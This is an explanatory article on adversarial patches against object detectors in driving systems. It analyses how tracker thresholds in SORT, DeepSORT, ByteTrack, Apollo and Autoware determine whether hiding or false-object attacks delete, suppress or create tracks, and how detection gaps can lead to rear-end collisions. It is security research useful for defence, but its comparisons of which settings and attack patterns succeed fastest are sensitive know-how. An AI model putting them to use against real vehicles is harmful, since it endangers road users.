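# Why per-frame attack success on object detectors overstates harm to object tracking

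## How detections in single frames become tracked objects

An object detector is a neural network that takes one camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars and many robots use detectors to find what is around them. Security researchers have shown that a printed patch or sticker can make a detector fail, and they usually report a patch's strength as the share of video frames in which it works. Yet a patch may hide a car from the detector in most frames while the car remains continuously in the list of objects that the driving software steers and brakes for.

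Per-frame attack success can overstate harm because the software acts on tracks. A track is the system's running record of one object (identity, position, velocity, class). A separate program, the tracker, builds each track from many frames, using rules that ignore brief errors. *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of attacks on the detector and the tracker together, and it argued that success against the detector does not directly imply success against the tracks. That holds well for the tracker it analysed, but trackers differ a good deal in how much error they tolerate, and much of the difference comes from a few settings.

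### What the per-frame success rate counts

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. For example, in *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) altered camera images so that YOLOv3, one of a popular family of fast detectors, returned swarms of small false boxes. The usual score for both kinds of attack is the per-frame success rate, which many papers call the attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of tested frames in which the detector errs as the attacker intended. For a hiding attack, it equals one minus the detection rate. Jia and colleagues quote a 72% success rate for an earlier sticker attack, which its inventors tested from a car driving at 30 km/h on real roads.

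An attack's success rate depends heavily on which frames are counted. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs along a car's line of approach, from 45 metres away to 4. They split the approach into nine distance bands and calculated a success rate for each from at least 400 frames. One sign carried RP2, a sticker pattern that Kevin Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018. It had an overall success rate of 71.2% against the detector YOLOv2, but that figure is the unweighted mean of the nine bands' rates, which differ widely.

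| Frames in which YOLOv2 missed the sign | 4–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–45 m (four bands) | Mean of nine bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign with RP2 | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 71.2% |
| Unaltered sign | 0% | 0% | 28.7% | 68.7% | 100% | 100% | 66.4% |

Wang and colleagues give no overall figure for the unaltered sign; the 66.4% comes from applying the same calculation to their detection rates. YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so five of the nine distance bands count as near-perfect successes for the patch even though the detector missed the sign without it. The patch raised the miss rate only within 10 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. Over the three bands from 5 to 20 metres, where detection matters most for stopping in time, the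 patch's success rate averaged 33.1%.

YOLOv2 is an old detector and an extreme case. Against the newer YOLOv5, the attack that Wang and colleagues chose as the most effective published scored 41.0% overall, and an unaltered sign would score 26.0% by the same method. The camera's path also matters. When they repeated the original test of RP2, from 0 to 30 feet (about 9 metres), they got 61.0%, close to the published 63.5%. The same pattern worked in only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 metres when viewed from the road, with the sign off to the side as in traffic.

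### One car, frame by frame

The dominant design for camera-based tracking is tracking-by-detection, in which a detector processes each frame separately and a tracker links the detections over time. Two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, work this way. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley et al., 2016) introduced SORT, the simplest version in wide use, with uses such as pedestrian tracking for autonomous vehicles in mind. Its code is a few hundred lines long, and the Python package discopat contains a full copy, so readers can trace exactly what happens to a car that comes into view.

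In the first frame, the detector returns a box around the car. No existing track matches it, so SORT starts a new one. The track stores seven numbers: the two coordinates of the box's centre, its area, its aspect ratio, and the rates at which the first three change. A single box gives no information about these rates, so the code sets them to zero and gives them a variance a thousand times larger than that of the position. The next few detections therefore determine the estimated rates almost entirely.

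Before handling the second frame, the tracker predicts where each tracked object will be. It uses a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the state of a moving object from noisy measurements, to shift each track by the distance the object would travel in one frame at its estimated velocity. The car's predicted box shows where it would be if it had kept moving as before.

Next comes association, which matches new detections to existing tracks. SORT scores each pair of detected and predicted boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of matches with the highest total score, and SORT discards any match with an IoU below 0.3. DeepSORT, SORT's successor, also compares what the objects look like, and Autoware checks distance and size. As Wu and colleagues note, association screens out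 some detection errors. A false box far from every predicted position cannot pull an existing track away and can at most start a new track.

When a detection does match, the filter blends it with the prediction. For a single coordinate the rule is

new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction), with K = P / (P + V),

where P is the variance of the prediction and V is the variance that the designers assign to the detector's measurements. This blending is smoothing. If K is 0.3, a box that jumps 10 pixels to the left moves the estimate by 3. A low V ties the track closely to the latest detection, and a high V leaves it nearer to its own prediction. Designers usually choose a value between 0.01 and 10, according to Jia and colleagues, and tune it to the quality of the detector.

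At this point the car is still not on the list that the tracker passes on. The tracker confirms a track only after a minimum number of detections, usually consecutive, and this number is the birth threshold, H. SORT's default is three matches in a row after the first detection, so the car appears in the output in its fourth frame. (The code waives the rule for the first three frames of a video.)

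Now suppose a patch hides the car for one frame. No detection matches the track, so the filter has nothing to blend and the track continues on predicted motion alone. Engineers call this coasting, as in *Joint Probabilistic Data Association Multi Object Tracker*, MathWorks' manual page for a commercial tracker. If the car's box comes back in the next frame and overlaps the prediction, the track resumes under the same identity. If the box stays missing, the tracker counts consecutive frames without a matched detection and deletes the track when the count reaches the death threshold, R. One match resets the count to zero.

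The reset explains most of the gap between per-frame success and harm to tracking. With R = 6, a patch that repeatedly hides the car for five frames and then lets it through for one has a per-frame success rate of 83%, but the tracker never deletes the track. A patch that hides the car for six frames in a row and then never again causes the tracker to delete the track, even though its success rate over ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second is only 2%. Deletion depends on the longest run of consecutive frames in which the attack succeeds, which a per-frame average does not measure. Real misses come at irregular intervals, so how long an attacker waits for a long enough run depends on chance.

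A tracker can keep a track internally without passing it to the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. Jia and colleagues model a tracker that keeps reporting a track while it coasts, so a hidden box doesn't change the output until the number of misses reaches R. The discopat implementation of SORT instead reports a track only in frames with a match, and a miss also resets the streak of hits that confirmed the track. A single miss therefore removes the car from the output for that frame and the next two, while the streak builds up again. A second miss in a row deletes the track.

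ByteTrack, a later tracker whose code is public as Hugging Face's *byte tracker*, also does not output coasting tracks, but one good match immediately restores the object under its old number. So the claim that brief errors leave the tracked object unchanged holds only if the tracker reports coasting tracks or the planner tolerates short gaps.

### Why designers accept missed frames

Detectors miss objects in some frames even when no one is attacking them. In the roadside recordings by Wang and colleagues, YOLOv5 found an unaltered stop sign in 98.7% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, 89.4% at 25 to 30 metres, and 52.3% at 30 to 35 metres. Software that dropped the sign at every miss would lose and regain it many times in one approach. Detectors also report objects that are not there. The birth threshold filters out occasional false boxes, and the death threshold stops an occasional miss from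 erasing a real object, though neither was originally a defence against attackers.

Both thresholds involve trade-offs. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, warns users of its tracking library that raising H, the number of consecutive frames required to start a track, prevents accidental tracks but "risks missing shorter tracks". A higher H also delays the planner's response to newly visible objects. If H is six, a car travelling at 30 mph with a camera running at 30 frames per second covers about 2.7 metres before the planner receives a new object. If H is too low, the planner treats stray boxes as obstacles.

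A long death threshold keeps a track alive through an occlusion, as when a lorry passes between the camera and a parked car. But objects that have left the scene also stay on the list longer, and Roboflow notes that a longer buffer can cause more identity switches, events in which a real object ends up on a different track from before. The prediction also gets worse the longer a track coasts. ByteTrack, for example, stops changing the height of the predicted box once it has lost the object, so the box gradually becomes too small for a car that the camera is approaching. With a short R, the tracker removes departed objects quickly, but it also drops objects that are only briefly hidden and then needs H new detections to restore them.

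SORT's very short default makes more sense given that Bewley describes the program as a baseline for developing other trackers and says that it "doesn't handle occlusion or re-entering objects".

### Thresholds in real systems

Published settings vary widely. The times in the table below assume 30 frames per second, except in the three rows from Wang and colleagues, which assume 20, the camera rate used in that paper's calculations. The DeepSORT row comes from the code packaged for ROS, the Robot Operating System, a common toolkit for building robots. ByteTrack's default buffer of 30 frames comes from a script on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and code. For SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, the setting is the number of misses allowed, so the tracker deletes a track one frame after reaching that number. Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker* documents the current version of Autoware,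 and Roboflow's *byte track tracker* describes the commercial toolkit.

| Tracker | Detections that confirm a track (H) | Must they be consecutive? | Misses in a row that delete it (R) | Does one match reset the miss count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule used by Jia and colleagues | 6 (0.2 s) | Yes | 60 (2 s) | Yes |
| Baidu Apollo, in Wang and colleagues | 4 (0.2 s) | Yes | 6 (0.3 s) | Yes |
| Autoware.AI, in Wang and colleagues | 3 (0.15 s) | Yes | 5 (0.25 s) | Yes |
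| Research tracker, in Wang and colleagues | 4 (0.2 s) | Yes | 40 (2 s) | Yes |
| SORT, default | 4 (0.13 s) | Yes | 2 (0.07 s) | Yes, but the object returns to the output only at the third new match |
| DeepSORT, default | 3 (0.1 s) | Yes; a miss before confirmation deletes the track | 31 (1 s) | Yes |
| ByteTrack, default | 2 (0.07 s) | Yes; a miss before confirmation deletes the track | 31 (1 s) | Yes |
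| Autoware, current | No count listed | Not applicable | Lifetime of 1 s | A match raises the track's probability of existence |
| Roboflow, default | 2 (0.07 s) | Yes | 30 (1 s) | Yes |

The two longest death thresholds in the table, used by Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, both come from a 2018 research paper by Ji Zhu and colleagues. That paper sets R to twice the frame rate and H to a fifth of it, which gives 60 and 6 at 30 frames per second, and 40 and 4 at 20. The 60-frame figure, which has been prominent in the argument about detector attacks, therefore rests on a single research tracker's choice of two seconds. Apollo and Autoware.AI, which were built to drive vehicles, drop an object's track after about a quarter to a third of a second. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments tend to use smaller values, and they also ran their tests with R = 5 and H = 2. Some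 production cars use different rules for keeping road signs in memory.

Implementations of the same tracker can also use different thresholds. SORT's original code allows one miss, but the copy of SORT that ships with ByteTrack on Hugging Face allows 30. MOTChallenge's *SORT20* entry for MOT20, a benchmark of crowded street scenes, allowed 100 misses and confirmed a track after one match. Readers need these numbers to interpret an attack's reported effect "on SORT".

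ByteTrack's confidence thresholds can also make a successful attack on a frame harmless, without the track having to coast. ByteTrack opens a new track only for a box with a confidence score of at least 0.6, but it will continue an existing track with a box that scores as low as 0.1 if the track had a match in the previous frame and the overlap is large enough. If a patch cuts a car's score from 0.9 to 0.3, a test that ignores boxes below 0.5 counts the frame as a success for the attacker, but ByteTrack can still match the weak box and update the track as usual.

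Autoware has moved away from fixed counts. An older version of its manual, the Autoware Foundation's *autoware multi object tracker*, listed a threshold of three measurements before the system considered a track of a pedestrian, bicycle or motorbike confident. The current manual lists no such threshold. Each track now has a probability of existence, which rises with a match and decays with time. In August 2025, a code change lengthened the half-life of that probability from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds "to mitigate tracker lost" (reproduced by the code-analysis service CodeScene, 2026). A second without detections now cuts the probability to a quarter of what it was, rather than to about a tenth, which makes the tracker more tolerant of missed detections.

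A rule of this kind sets no fixed number of consecutive misses that an attacker must cause, because the outcome also depends on how high the probability was when the misses began. Autoware also accepts up to twelve streams of detections, including lidar (laser ranging) and radar. In a car with those sensors, a patch that hides an object from the camera may still leave its track with plenty of matches from the other sensors.

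## How many frames it takes to delete or create a track

To delete a track, a hiding attack needs a run of at least R successful frames, where R is the death threshold. How long that takes depends on the per-frame success rate, p, and on how the successes are distributed across frames. The calculation is easiest when frames are independent, meaning that the attack succeeds with probability p in every frame, regardless of what happened in earlier frames. Frames in real video aren't independent, because neighbouring frames look nearly alike, but the independent case gives exact answers to start from.

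### The average wait for a run of misses

Each time the attack fails, the tracker's count of misses returns to zero and the attacker starts again. The chance of going straight from a fresh start to R successes is p^R. The number of failures before the first complete run therefore follows a geometric distribution, the one that describes how often a gambler loses before a first win, and its average is (1 − p^R)/p^R. *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) proves this in an appendix, for a problem in quantum computing with the same structure. Each frame is a failure with probability 1 − p, so dividing the average number of failures by 1 − p gives the average number of frames:

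average wait = (1 − p^R) / ((1 − p) × p^R)

For example, with p = 0.9 and R = 6, p^R is 0.531 and the wait is 0.469 / 0.0531, or about 9 frames. With p still at 0.9 and R = 60, p^R is 0.0018 and the wait is about 5,555 frames, or 185 seconds at 30 frames per second.

The table below applies the formula to the death thresholds of the trackers described earlier and of *SWTrack* (2024), a research tracker for 3D driving data that deletes a track after four frames without a detection. The 72% column corresponds to the success rate of the road-tested sticker attack that Jia and colleagues quote.

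| Average frames until deletion | R | p = 50% | p = 72% | p = 90% | p = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT, default | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SWTrack | 4 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Autoware.AI | 5 | 62 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| Baidu Apollo | 6 | 126 | 22 | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSORT and ByteTrack, default | 31 | 4.3 billion | 94,519 | 252 | 44 |
| Rule used by Jia and colleagues | 60 | over 10^18 | 1.3 billion | 5,555 | 118 |

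Each extra frame in R multiplies the wait by roughly 1/p. At p = 0.5 the wait doubles with every added frame, and at p = 0.9 it grows tenfold with about 22 added frames. Even a mediocre attack can therefore delete a track quickly if the threshold is short, but it has almost no chance if the threshold is long. At 30 frames per second, the 72% sticker would delete a track in 0.7 seconds under Apollo's threshold, in 53 minutes under DeepSORT's, and in about 16 months under the 60-frame rule. Whether per-frame success overstates the harm to an established track depends more on the deletion threshold than on any property of the attack.

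An average can mislead when the encounter is short. A car travelling at 30 mph covers the 45 metres of Wang and colleagues' stop-sign approach in about 3.4 seconds, or 100 frames at 30 frames per second. The attack needs a long enough run of successes within those 100 frames. A recursion in *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2022) gives the exact chance of this. The first run of R successes ends on frame R with probability p^R, and on each of the next R frames with probability (1 − p) × p^R. For R = 60, the chance within 100 frames is p^60 × (1 + 40 × (1 − p)), which is 0.9% for p = 0.9, 14% for p = 0.95 and 54% for p = 0.98. Carried further, the same recursion gives a 90% attack a 29% chance against DeepSORT's threshold of 31. Against Apollo's threshold of 6, the 72% sticker would succeed in more than 99% of approaches if its frames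 were independent.

### Is 98% success really necessary?

Jia and colleagues concluded that a detector-only attack needs a success rate of over 98% to affect tracking, and that no existing attack reached that rate. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeat the figure in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, writing that success of over 98% "may be required to alter tracking outcomes".

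Jia and colleagues set R to 60, note that the attack must fool at least 60 consecutive frames, and express this as a success rate above 59/60, or 98.3%. But a success rate measures only the share of frames the attack fools, and the track is deleted only if enough of those frames are consecutive.

A rate of 98.3% is not enough to guarantee deletion. An attack that fails on exactly every sixtieth frame has that success rate forever and never produces a run longer than 59. If the frames are independent instead, the chance of fooling all 60 frames of a given two-second window is (59/60)^60, or 36%. An attacker who needs the track gone by a particular moment, say before the car reaches its braking distance, would need a per-frame rate of about 99.9% to be 95% sure of fooling one chosen window. (In one passage Jia and colleagues themselves write that even a 98% rate "is not enough".)

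A high per-frame success rate is also not necessary. One unbroken run of 60 frames deletes the track whatever happens in the rest of the video, and in a ten-second clip of 300 frames that run is a success rate of 20%. Even if frames are independent, an attacker who can wait does not need 98%. At p = 0.95, the average wait for a run of 60 is 414 frames, or 14 seconds, which is too long for a passing car but not for a car that follows the target down a motorway. An attack can also succeed without reaching the death threshold, because an object that reappears away from its predicted position may fail to rejoin its old track. In the video tests by Jia and colleagues, a detector-only attack sometimes succeeded this way well before 60 frames.

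The division supports only the narrower claim that above a success rate of 59/60, or about 98.3%, a long recording must contain a run of 60 successes. However the failures fall, there are too few to break up every run. In the 300-frame clip, four failures leave 296 successes in at most five runs, so at least one run must reach 60. Five failures can keep every run at 50 or below. Deletion therefore becomes unavoidable over time above roughly 98.3%, but the paper presents that rate as the minimum needed for deletion to happen at all.

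The 98% figure also applies only to R = 60, so it is not a general requirement for attacks on object tracking. The same division gives 83% for Apollo's threshold of 6 and 80% for the R = 5 setting that Jia and colleagues also tested. Several published attacks come close to 80% or exceed it in at least some conditions. Still, against a tracker that coasts for two seconds, an attack that fools 70% or 80% of frames more or less at random will practically never delete an established track.

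### Objects the tracker has not confirmed yet

Everything so far assumes that the tracker already follows the object. But a patch on a parked car or a road sign may disrupt detection from the moment the object comes into view, before the tracker has a track for it. The tracker needs H detections in a row to confirm a track, and each frame in which the attack succeeds resets the count to zero. The run formula still applies, with H in place of R and the detection rate, 1 − p, in place of p.

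If an attack hides a real object in 70% of frames, the detector finds it in the other 30%. With H = 4, the tracker then takes an average of 175 frames, or nearly 6 seconds, to confirm the object, compared with about 5 frames if the detector found it in 90% of frames. Under the attack, the tracker has a 57% chance of never confirming the object during the 100 frames of the 30 mph approach. The same attack would take about two hours on average to delete an established DeepSORT track.

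A lower birth threshold shortens the delay considerably but produces more false tracks. At a 30% detection rate, creating a track takes an average of 51 frames with DeepSORT's H of 3 and 14 with ByteTrack's H of 2.

Some trackers deliberately delete new tracks sooner than established ones. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track once it is at least half a second old and has five matches. It deletes a confirmed track after half a second without a match, but an unconfirmed one after only 0.2 seconds. The shorter limit is meant to remove false detections quickly, but a real object under attack can miss matches much like a false detection does. At 30 frames per second, the limits are about 15 and 6 missed frames. An attack that succeeds on 70% of frames would need around 700 frames on average to cause 15 misses in a row, and 25 to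 cause 6.

*ModTrack* (2026), a tracker that combines several sensors, softens the birth rule in a different way, by lowering the count of matches by one after a miss instead of resetting it to zero. If such a counter had to reach four, and no separate limit on misses intervened, an object detected in 30% of frames would need 115 frames on average, compared with 175 under the consecutive rule. The improvement is modest because the count falls more often than it rises at that detection rate.

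### When the rules make the attack worse

After deleting a track, the tracker treats the object as new. The object then has to pass the birth threshold again while the attack continues, which can make the tracker's output worse than the detector's. With p = 0.9 and Apollo's settings of H = 4 and R = 6, the tracker deletes the track after about 9 frames and needs about 11,110 to create it again. At 30 frames per second, it tracks the object for 0.3 seconds and then loses it for more than six minutes, even though the detector still finds the object in one frame out of ten.

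The long-run share of frames in which the tracker lists the object is the average life of a track divided by the average length of a full cycle. The table assumes that frames are independent and that the tracker keeps reporting a track while the track coasts.

| Attack's per-frame success | Frames in which the detector finds the object | Frames in which the tracker lists it (H = 4, R = 6) |
|---|---|---|
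| 50% | 50% | 81% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% |
| 70% | 30% | 13% |
| 80% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.08% |

The two shares cross at a success rate of about 62%. Below that, the tracker repairs some of the damage and the per-frame rate overstates the harm, as the usual argument holds. Above it, the per-frame rate understates the harm. Under the rules, the tracker nearly always lists an object that the detector usually finds, and hardly ever lists one that the detector usually misses.

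A longer death threshold can postpone this effect beyond the end of any realistic encounter, though it doesn't remove it. With H = 6 and R = 60, a 90% attack would eventually leave the object listed in only 0.5% of frames, but the first deletion takes three minutes on average. For long thresholds, the outcome therefore depends on whether the tracker had confirmed the object before the attack began.

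### False objects

An appearing attack must meet the birth threshold H to create a track. If it places a false box in half of all frames, it needs 14 frames on average when H = 3 and 126 when H = 6. At 30 frames per second, raising the threshold from 3 to 6 increases the average time from about half a second to about four seconds. At a success rate of 90%, the attack needs only 9 frames on average when H = 6.

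Creating a false track is slightly harder than these numbers suggest. The tracker counts only boxes that it can link together, so each false box has to appear close to the position the tracker predicted after the last one. False boxes scattered around the image would start many separate tracks and confirm few of them.

Once the tracker has confirmed a false object, a long death threshold helps the attacker. Six successful frames in a row can put a false obstacle on the list, and with R = 60 the tracker keeps it there for two more seconds without any further success, as long as it reports coasting tracks. An attack that places the box in just 5% of later frames would keep the track alive for another 414 frames on average, or 14 seconds. The two-second memory that defeats most hiding attacks therefore makes a weak appearing attack last longer, and a per-frame score of 5% doesn't measure how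 long the false track lasts.

### When successes come in clusters

The probability of a long run of successful frames depends heavily on whether the frames are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Distance, viewing angle and light change slowly, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, the RP2 sticker's success rate varied so much with distance that its 71.2% average cannot be used as a constant probability for every frame.

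The simplest model with clusters is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of success in each frame depends only on whether the attack succeeded in the frame before. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability 0.98 after a success and 0.18 after a failure. It then succeeds in 90% of frames overall, as in the earlier examples. But its runs of success now average 50 frames, and its runs of failure average between five and six.

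If each success has a 98% chance of being followed by another, a run that has begun reaches 60 frames with probability 0.98^59, or 30%. For independent frames with the same 90% average, the probability is 0.9^59, or 0.2%. The average wait for a 60-frame run, counted from a failure, is 5,555 frames when frames are independent but only 133, a little over 4 seconds, when successes cluster this way. So an attack with a 90% success rate can be harmless or dangerous to a tracker with a two-second threshold, depending on how its successes cluster, which the success rate does not measure.

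| Attack with 90% average success | Independent frames | Clustered frames |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run, once begun, reaches 60 frames | 0.2% | 30% |
| Average frames to a run of 60 | 5,555 | 133 |
| Average frames to a run of 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Average frames until four detections in a row | 11,110 | 95 |
| Frames in which the tracker lists the object (H = 4, R = 6) | 0.08% | 11% |

Clustering hardly changes the wait for a run of 6 successes, since nearly any run of successes is long enough. At short thresholds, it greatly shortens the wait for the object's return. The attack's failures also cluster, so the detector often finds the object four times in a row, and the tracker restores it after about 95 frames. The object is then on the tracker's list in 11% of frames, close to the detector's 10%. The severe amplification in the previous table is therefore partly due to the independence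 assumption. Real attacks probably fall between the two columns, and only publishing the sequence of hits and misses would show where.

To delete a track, a long run of misses must also occur while the track exists. RP2's unbroken misses beyond 25 metres occurred where YOLOv2 did not detect the unaltered sign either, so there was no track to delete.

### Rules that count matches within a window

Engineers who track aircraft and ships by radar faced the same problem decades earlier, because their sensors also miss targets and report false ones. They often use an M-of-N rule, which is more forgiving than a consecutive count because it confirms a track when at least M of the last N scans contain a match. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses a version in which three matches within four scans start a track. A single miss between matches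 doesn't prevent the track from starting, but two misses after the first match restart the process.

*Track acquisition performance analysis* (1993) modelled a tracker that confirms a track after M matches within N frames and deletes it after K misses in a row. It measured performance by the expected number of frames needed to confirm a real target and by the density of false tracks. Many sensor systems use this combination of a window for starting tracks and consecutive misses for dropping them, according to Worsham's *Sliding Window Track Acquisition and Loss Performance* (2018). A real object can therefore be missed in some frames and still get a track, and it keeps that track unless it is missed K times in a row.

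Deletion can use a window too. MathWorks' *Introduction to Track Logic* configures a tracker to confirm a track after three matches in five updates and delete it after five misses in six. In its example, the sensor at first detects an object in every other update, and the tracker confirms the track at the fifth. A rule that required three consecutive matches would never confirm a track from this pattern. The tracker deletes the track at the ninth update, after misses in the fourth and the sixth through ninth, even though the window also includes the match in the fifth.

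If a patch repeatedly hides a car for five frames and then shows it for one, a consecutive rule with R = 6 never deletes the track, but the five-of-six rule deletes it in the fifth frame. The next table compares the two kinds of rule for independent frames.

| Average frames when the attack hides the object in | 50% of frames | 70% of frames | 90% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete after 6 misses in a row | 126 | 25 | 9 |
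| Delete after 5 misses in the last 6 | 27 | 10 | 6 |
| Confirm after 3 matches in a row | 14 | 51 | 1,110 |
| Confirm after 3 matches in the last 5 | 7 | 18 | 243 |

Windows make it easier both to delete a track and to create one. An attacked object loses its track sooner but also regains one sooner. The looser birth rule also helps an attacker who wants to invent an object. At 50% success, a false track takes 7 frames on average to create instead of 14.

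A small attack can also do more when the birth rule is stricter. MathWorks' *Assessing Performance with the Tracker Operating Characteristic* describes a car radar design in which the tracker must confirm a real target with 90% probability within four looks. The sensor needs a detection probability of 0.55 if the rule requires two matches in four looks, 0.81 if it requires three, and 0.97 if it requires all four. If detection is nearly perfect beforehand, an attack that hides the target in one look out of ten would make the tracker miss the 90% requirement only under the strictest rule. However, the loosest rule produces an expected 18 false tracks in that scenario, compared with one for each of the stricter rules.

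Some vehicles use these windows. The tracker in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) counts the matches within a recent window. It accepts a track provisionally when the count reaches one threshold, confirms it at a higher one, and removes it when the count falls below a third, low threshold. An attack on such a system has to keep the number of matches low over the whole window, but it does not have to suppress every match.

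A deletion rule with a long enough window effectively tests the average detection rate. The radar-camera tracker in *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking via Fusion of mmWave Radar and Camera* (2024) deletes a track after 20 consecutive misses, but it also deletes one whose visibility score, a measure of how consistently the sensors have detected the object, falls below 60%. Suppose the score is the share of frames in the track's life that have a detection. If the sensors have detected an object in 100 straight frames, an attack that then hides it in 70% of frames brings the share below 60% after about 133 more frames. Under the 20-miss rule alone, deletion would take more than 4,000 frames on average. An attack with a 35% success rate would never trigger the visibility rule. The per-frame success rate is therefore close to the right measure for this tracker, because the attacker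 has to bring the average detection rate below a fixed threshold.

The track's age also matters here. After 1,000 clean frames, a track would last about 1,333 frames under the 70% attack before its score fell low enough for deletion, though the 20-miss rule could by chance end it earlier.

### Rules that keep a score

Counting treats every match as equally good evidence. Umut Orguner's lecture slides on the subject, *Target Tracking*, show two sets of detections, one close to a smooth path and one scattered, that a counting rule cannot tell apart. A score-based rule weighs them differently. It compares two explanations for the detections so far, that they come from a real object or that they are all false alarms, and keeps the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. After each frame the score changes as follows:

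- after a match, add ln(P_D × f / β)
- after a miss, add ln(1 − P_D × P_G)

P_D is the probability that the sensor detects a real object, and β is the rate of false alarms. f measures how well the detection fits the predicted position, and P_G is the probability that a real detection falls inside the area the tracker searches around that position. A match close to the prediction raises the score more than a distant one, and a miss always lowers it. The designer derives the thresholds from the error rates the system can tolerate. For example, the tracker confirms a track when the score exceeds the logarithm of (1 − the acceptable rate of rejected real tracks) / (the acceptable rate of confirmed false ones).

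MathWorks' *trackScoreLogic* gives an example with P_D = 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of one in a million. The first detection brings the score to 11.4, each later match adds about 11, and each miss subtracts 2.3. The software deletes the track when the score falls more than 5 points below its highest value, which takes three misses in a row. A match after two misses adds more than the misses subtracted, so the score reaches a new maximum. With these numbers, the rule is equivalent to a death threshold of R = 3, and a 90% attack would end the track in about 4 frames.

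However, misses accumulate when the matches between them are too weak to cancel them. Suppose false alarms are so common, or the boxes so badly placed, that a match adds only 1 point. A patch that hides the object in two of every three frames then lowers the score by 3.6 points per cycle. The tracker deletes the track at the third miss, in the fourth frame, even though the detector never missed the object more than twice in a row. An attack that lets some boxes through but shifts them away from the object can therefore do more damage under a score-based rule than its rate of complete misses suggests.

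Orguner warns that an absolute score threshold makes the tracker extremely slow to delete a target that it has followed for a long time. In the MathWorks example, 100 matches would build up about 1,100 points, and the tracker would need some 480 consecutive misses, or 16 seconds of video, to bring the score back to zero. An attack that succeeded in fewer than about 83% of frames would not lower the score on average. Designers can avoid this by adding up only recent changes or by giving older evidence less weight. MathWorks uses a fix that Orguner attributes to Samuel Blackman, a co-author of a standard textbook on tracking. The designer picks a number of consecutive misses that ought to end a track, say five, calculates how many points those misses would subtract, and sets the tracker to delete any track whose score falls that far from its peak.

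The number of misses it takes to delete a track depends on the designer's estimate of P_D. With a permitted fall of 5 points, and if real detections always land inside the search area, a tracker that assumes P_D = 0.99 deletes a track after two straight misses, one that assumes 0.9 after three, and one that assumes 0.5 after eight. A higher estimate makes a hiding attack easier because the tracker treats each miss as stronger evidence that the object is not there.

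Some trackers convert the score to a probability that the object exists. Musicki, Evans and Stankovic (1994), in *Integrated probabilistic data association*, built that probability into the tracking algorithm, so that the same calculation links detections to tracks and decides when tracks begin and end. In *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023), the tracker confirms a track when the probability rises above an upper bound and ends it when the probability falls below a lower one. The method assumes that an existing object has some chance of vanishing between scans. This limits how high the probability can rise, so a long history can only delay a track's deletion.

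Bayes' rule determines how fast such a probability falls. If it starts at 99%, an object survives from one frame to the next with probability 0.99, and P_D is 0.9, three consecutive misses reduce it to 83%, then 32%, then 4%. If P_D is 0.5, it takes ten misses to fall below 5%. In Autoware's version, the decay follows elapsed time, so the number of frames in which an attack must cause a miss also depends on the camera's frame rate.

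## What errors do to a track that survives

An intact track means only that the tracker still lists the object. The planner also needs the object's position, speed and class, and an attack can corrupt all three without pushing the track to the death threshold. The harm depends on what the object is doing while the detector errs, and on whether the detector misses the object or puts its box in the wrong place.

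### Coasting while the car ahead brakes

While a track coasts, the tracker predicts the object's position from its last estimated velocity. This works well for a parked car or one that holds its speed and lane. If the object starts to accelerate or brake at a rate a when coasting begins, after t seconds the estimated speed is wrong by a × t and the position by ½ × a × t².

Suppose the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s². Its predicted position is off by 0.06 metres after 0.2 seconds and by 6 metres after 2 seconds. The prediction places the car farther away than it really is, which is the dangerous direction. The table shows the effect on a car following 20 metres behind at 30 mph. It assumes both cars start at the same speed, and the follower holds its speed during the gap and brakes as soon as detections return.

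| Gap in detections | Position error, lead car braking at 3 m/s² | Speed error | Braking the follower then needs | Position error, lead car braking at 7 m/s² | Braking the follower then needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.8 m/s² | 0 | 2.7 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 0.06 m | 0.6 m/s | 1.9 m/s² | 0.14 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 0.3 s | 0.14 m | 0.9 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 0.32 m | 3.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 3 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 3.5 m | 4.6 m/s² |
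| 2 s | 6 m | 6 m/s | 3.9 m/s² | 14 m | 14.9 m/s² |

Tyres on a dry road can deliver about 10 m/s² of braking, so in the last case the follower cannot brake hard enough and hits a car it was still tracking. The tracker's two-second memory makes a track hard to delete, but it also gives the position error time to grow large. Under Apollo's death threshold of six frames, or 0.3 seconds at 20 frames per second, coasting adds almost no danger because the tracker deletes the track before the error can grow.

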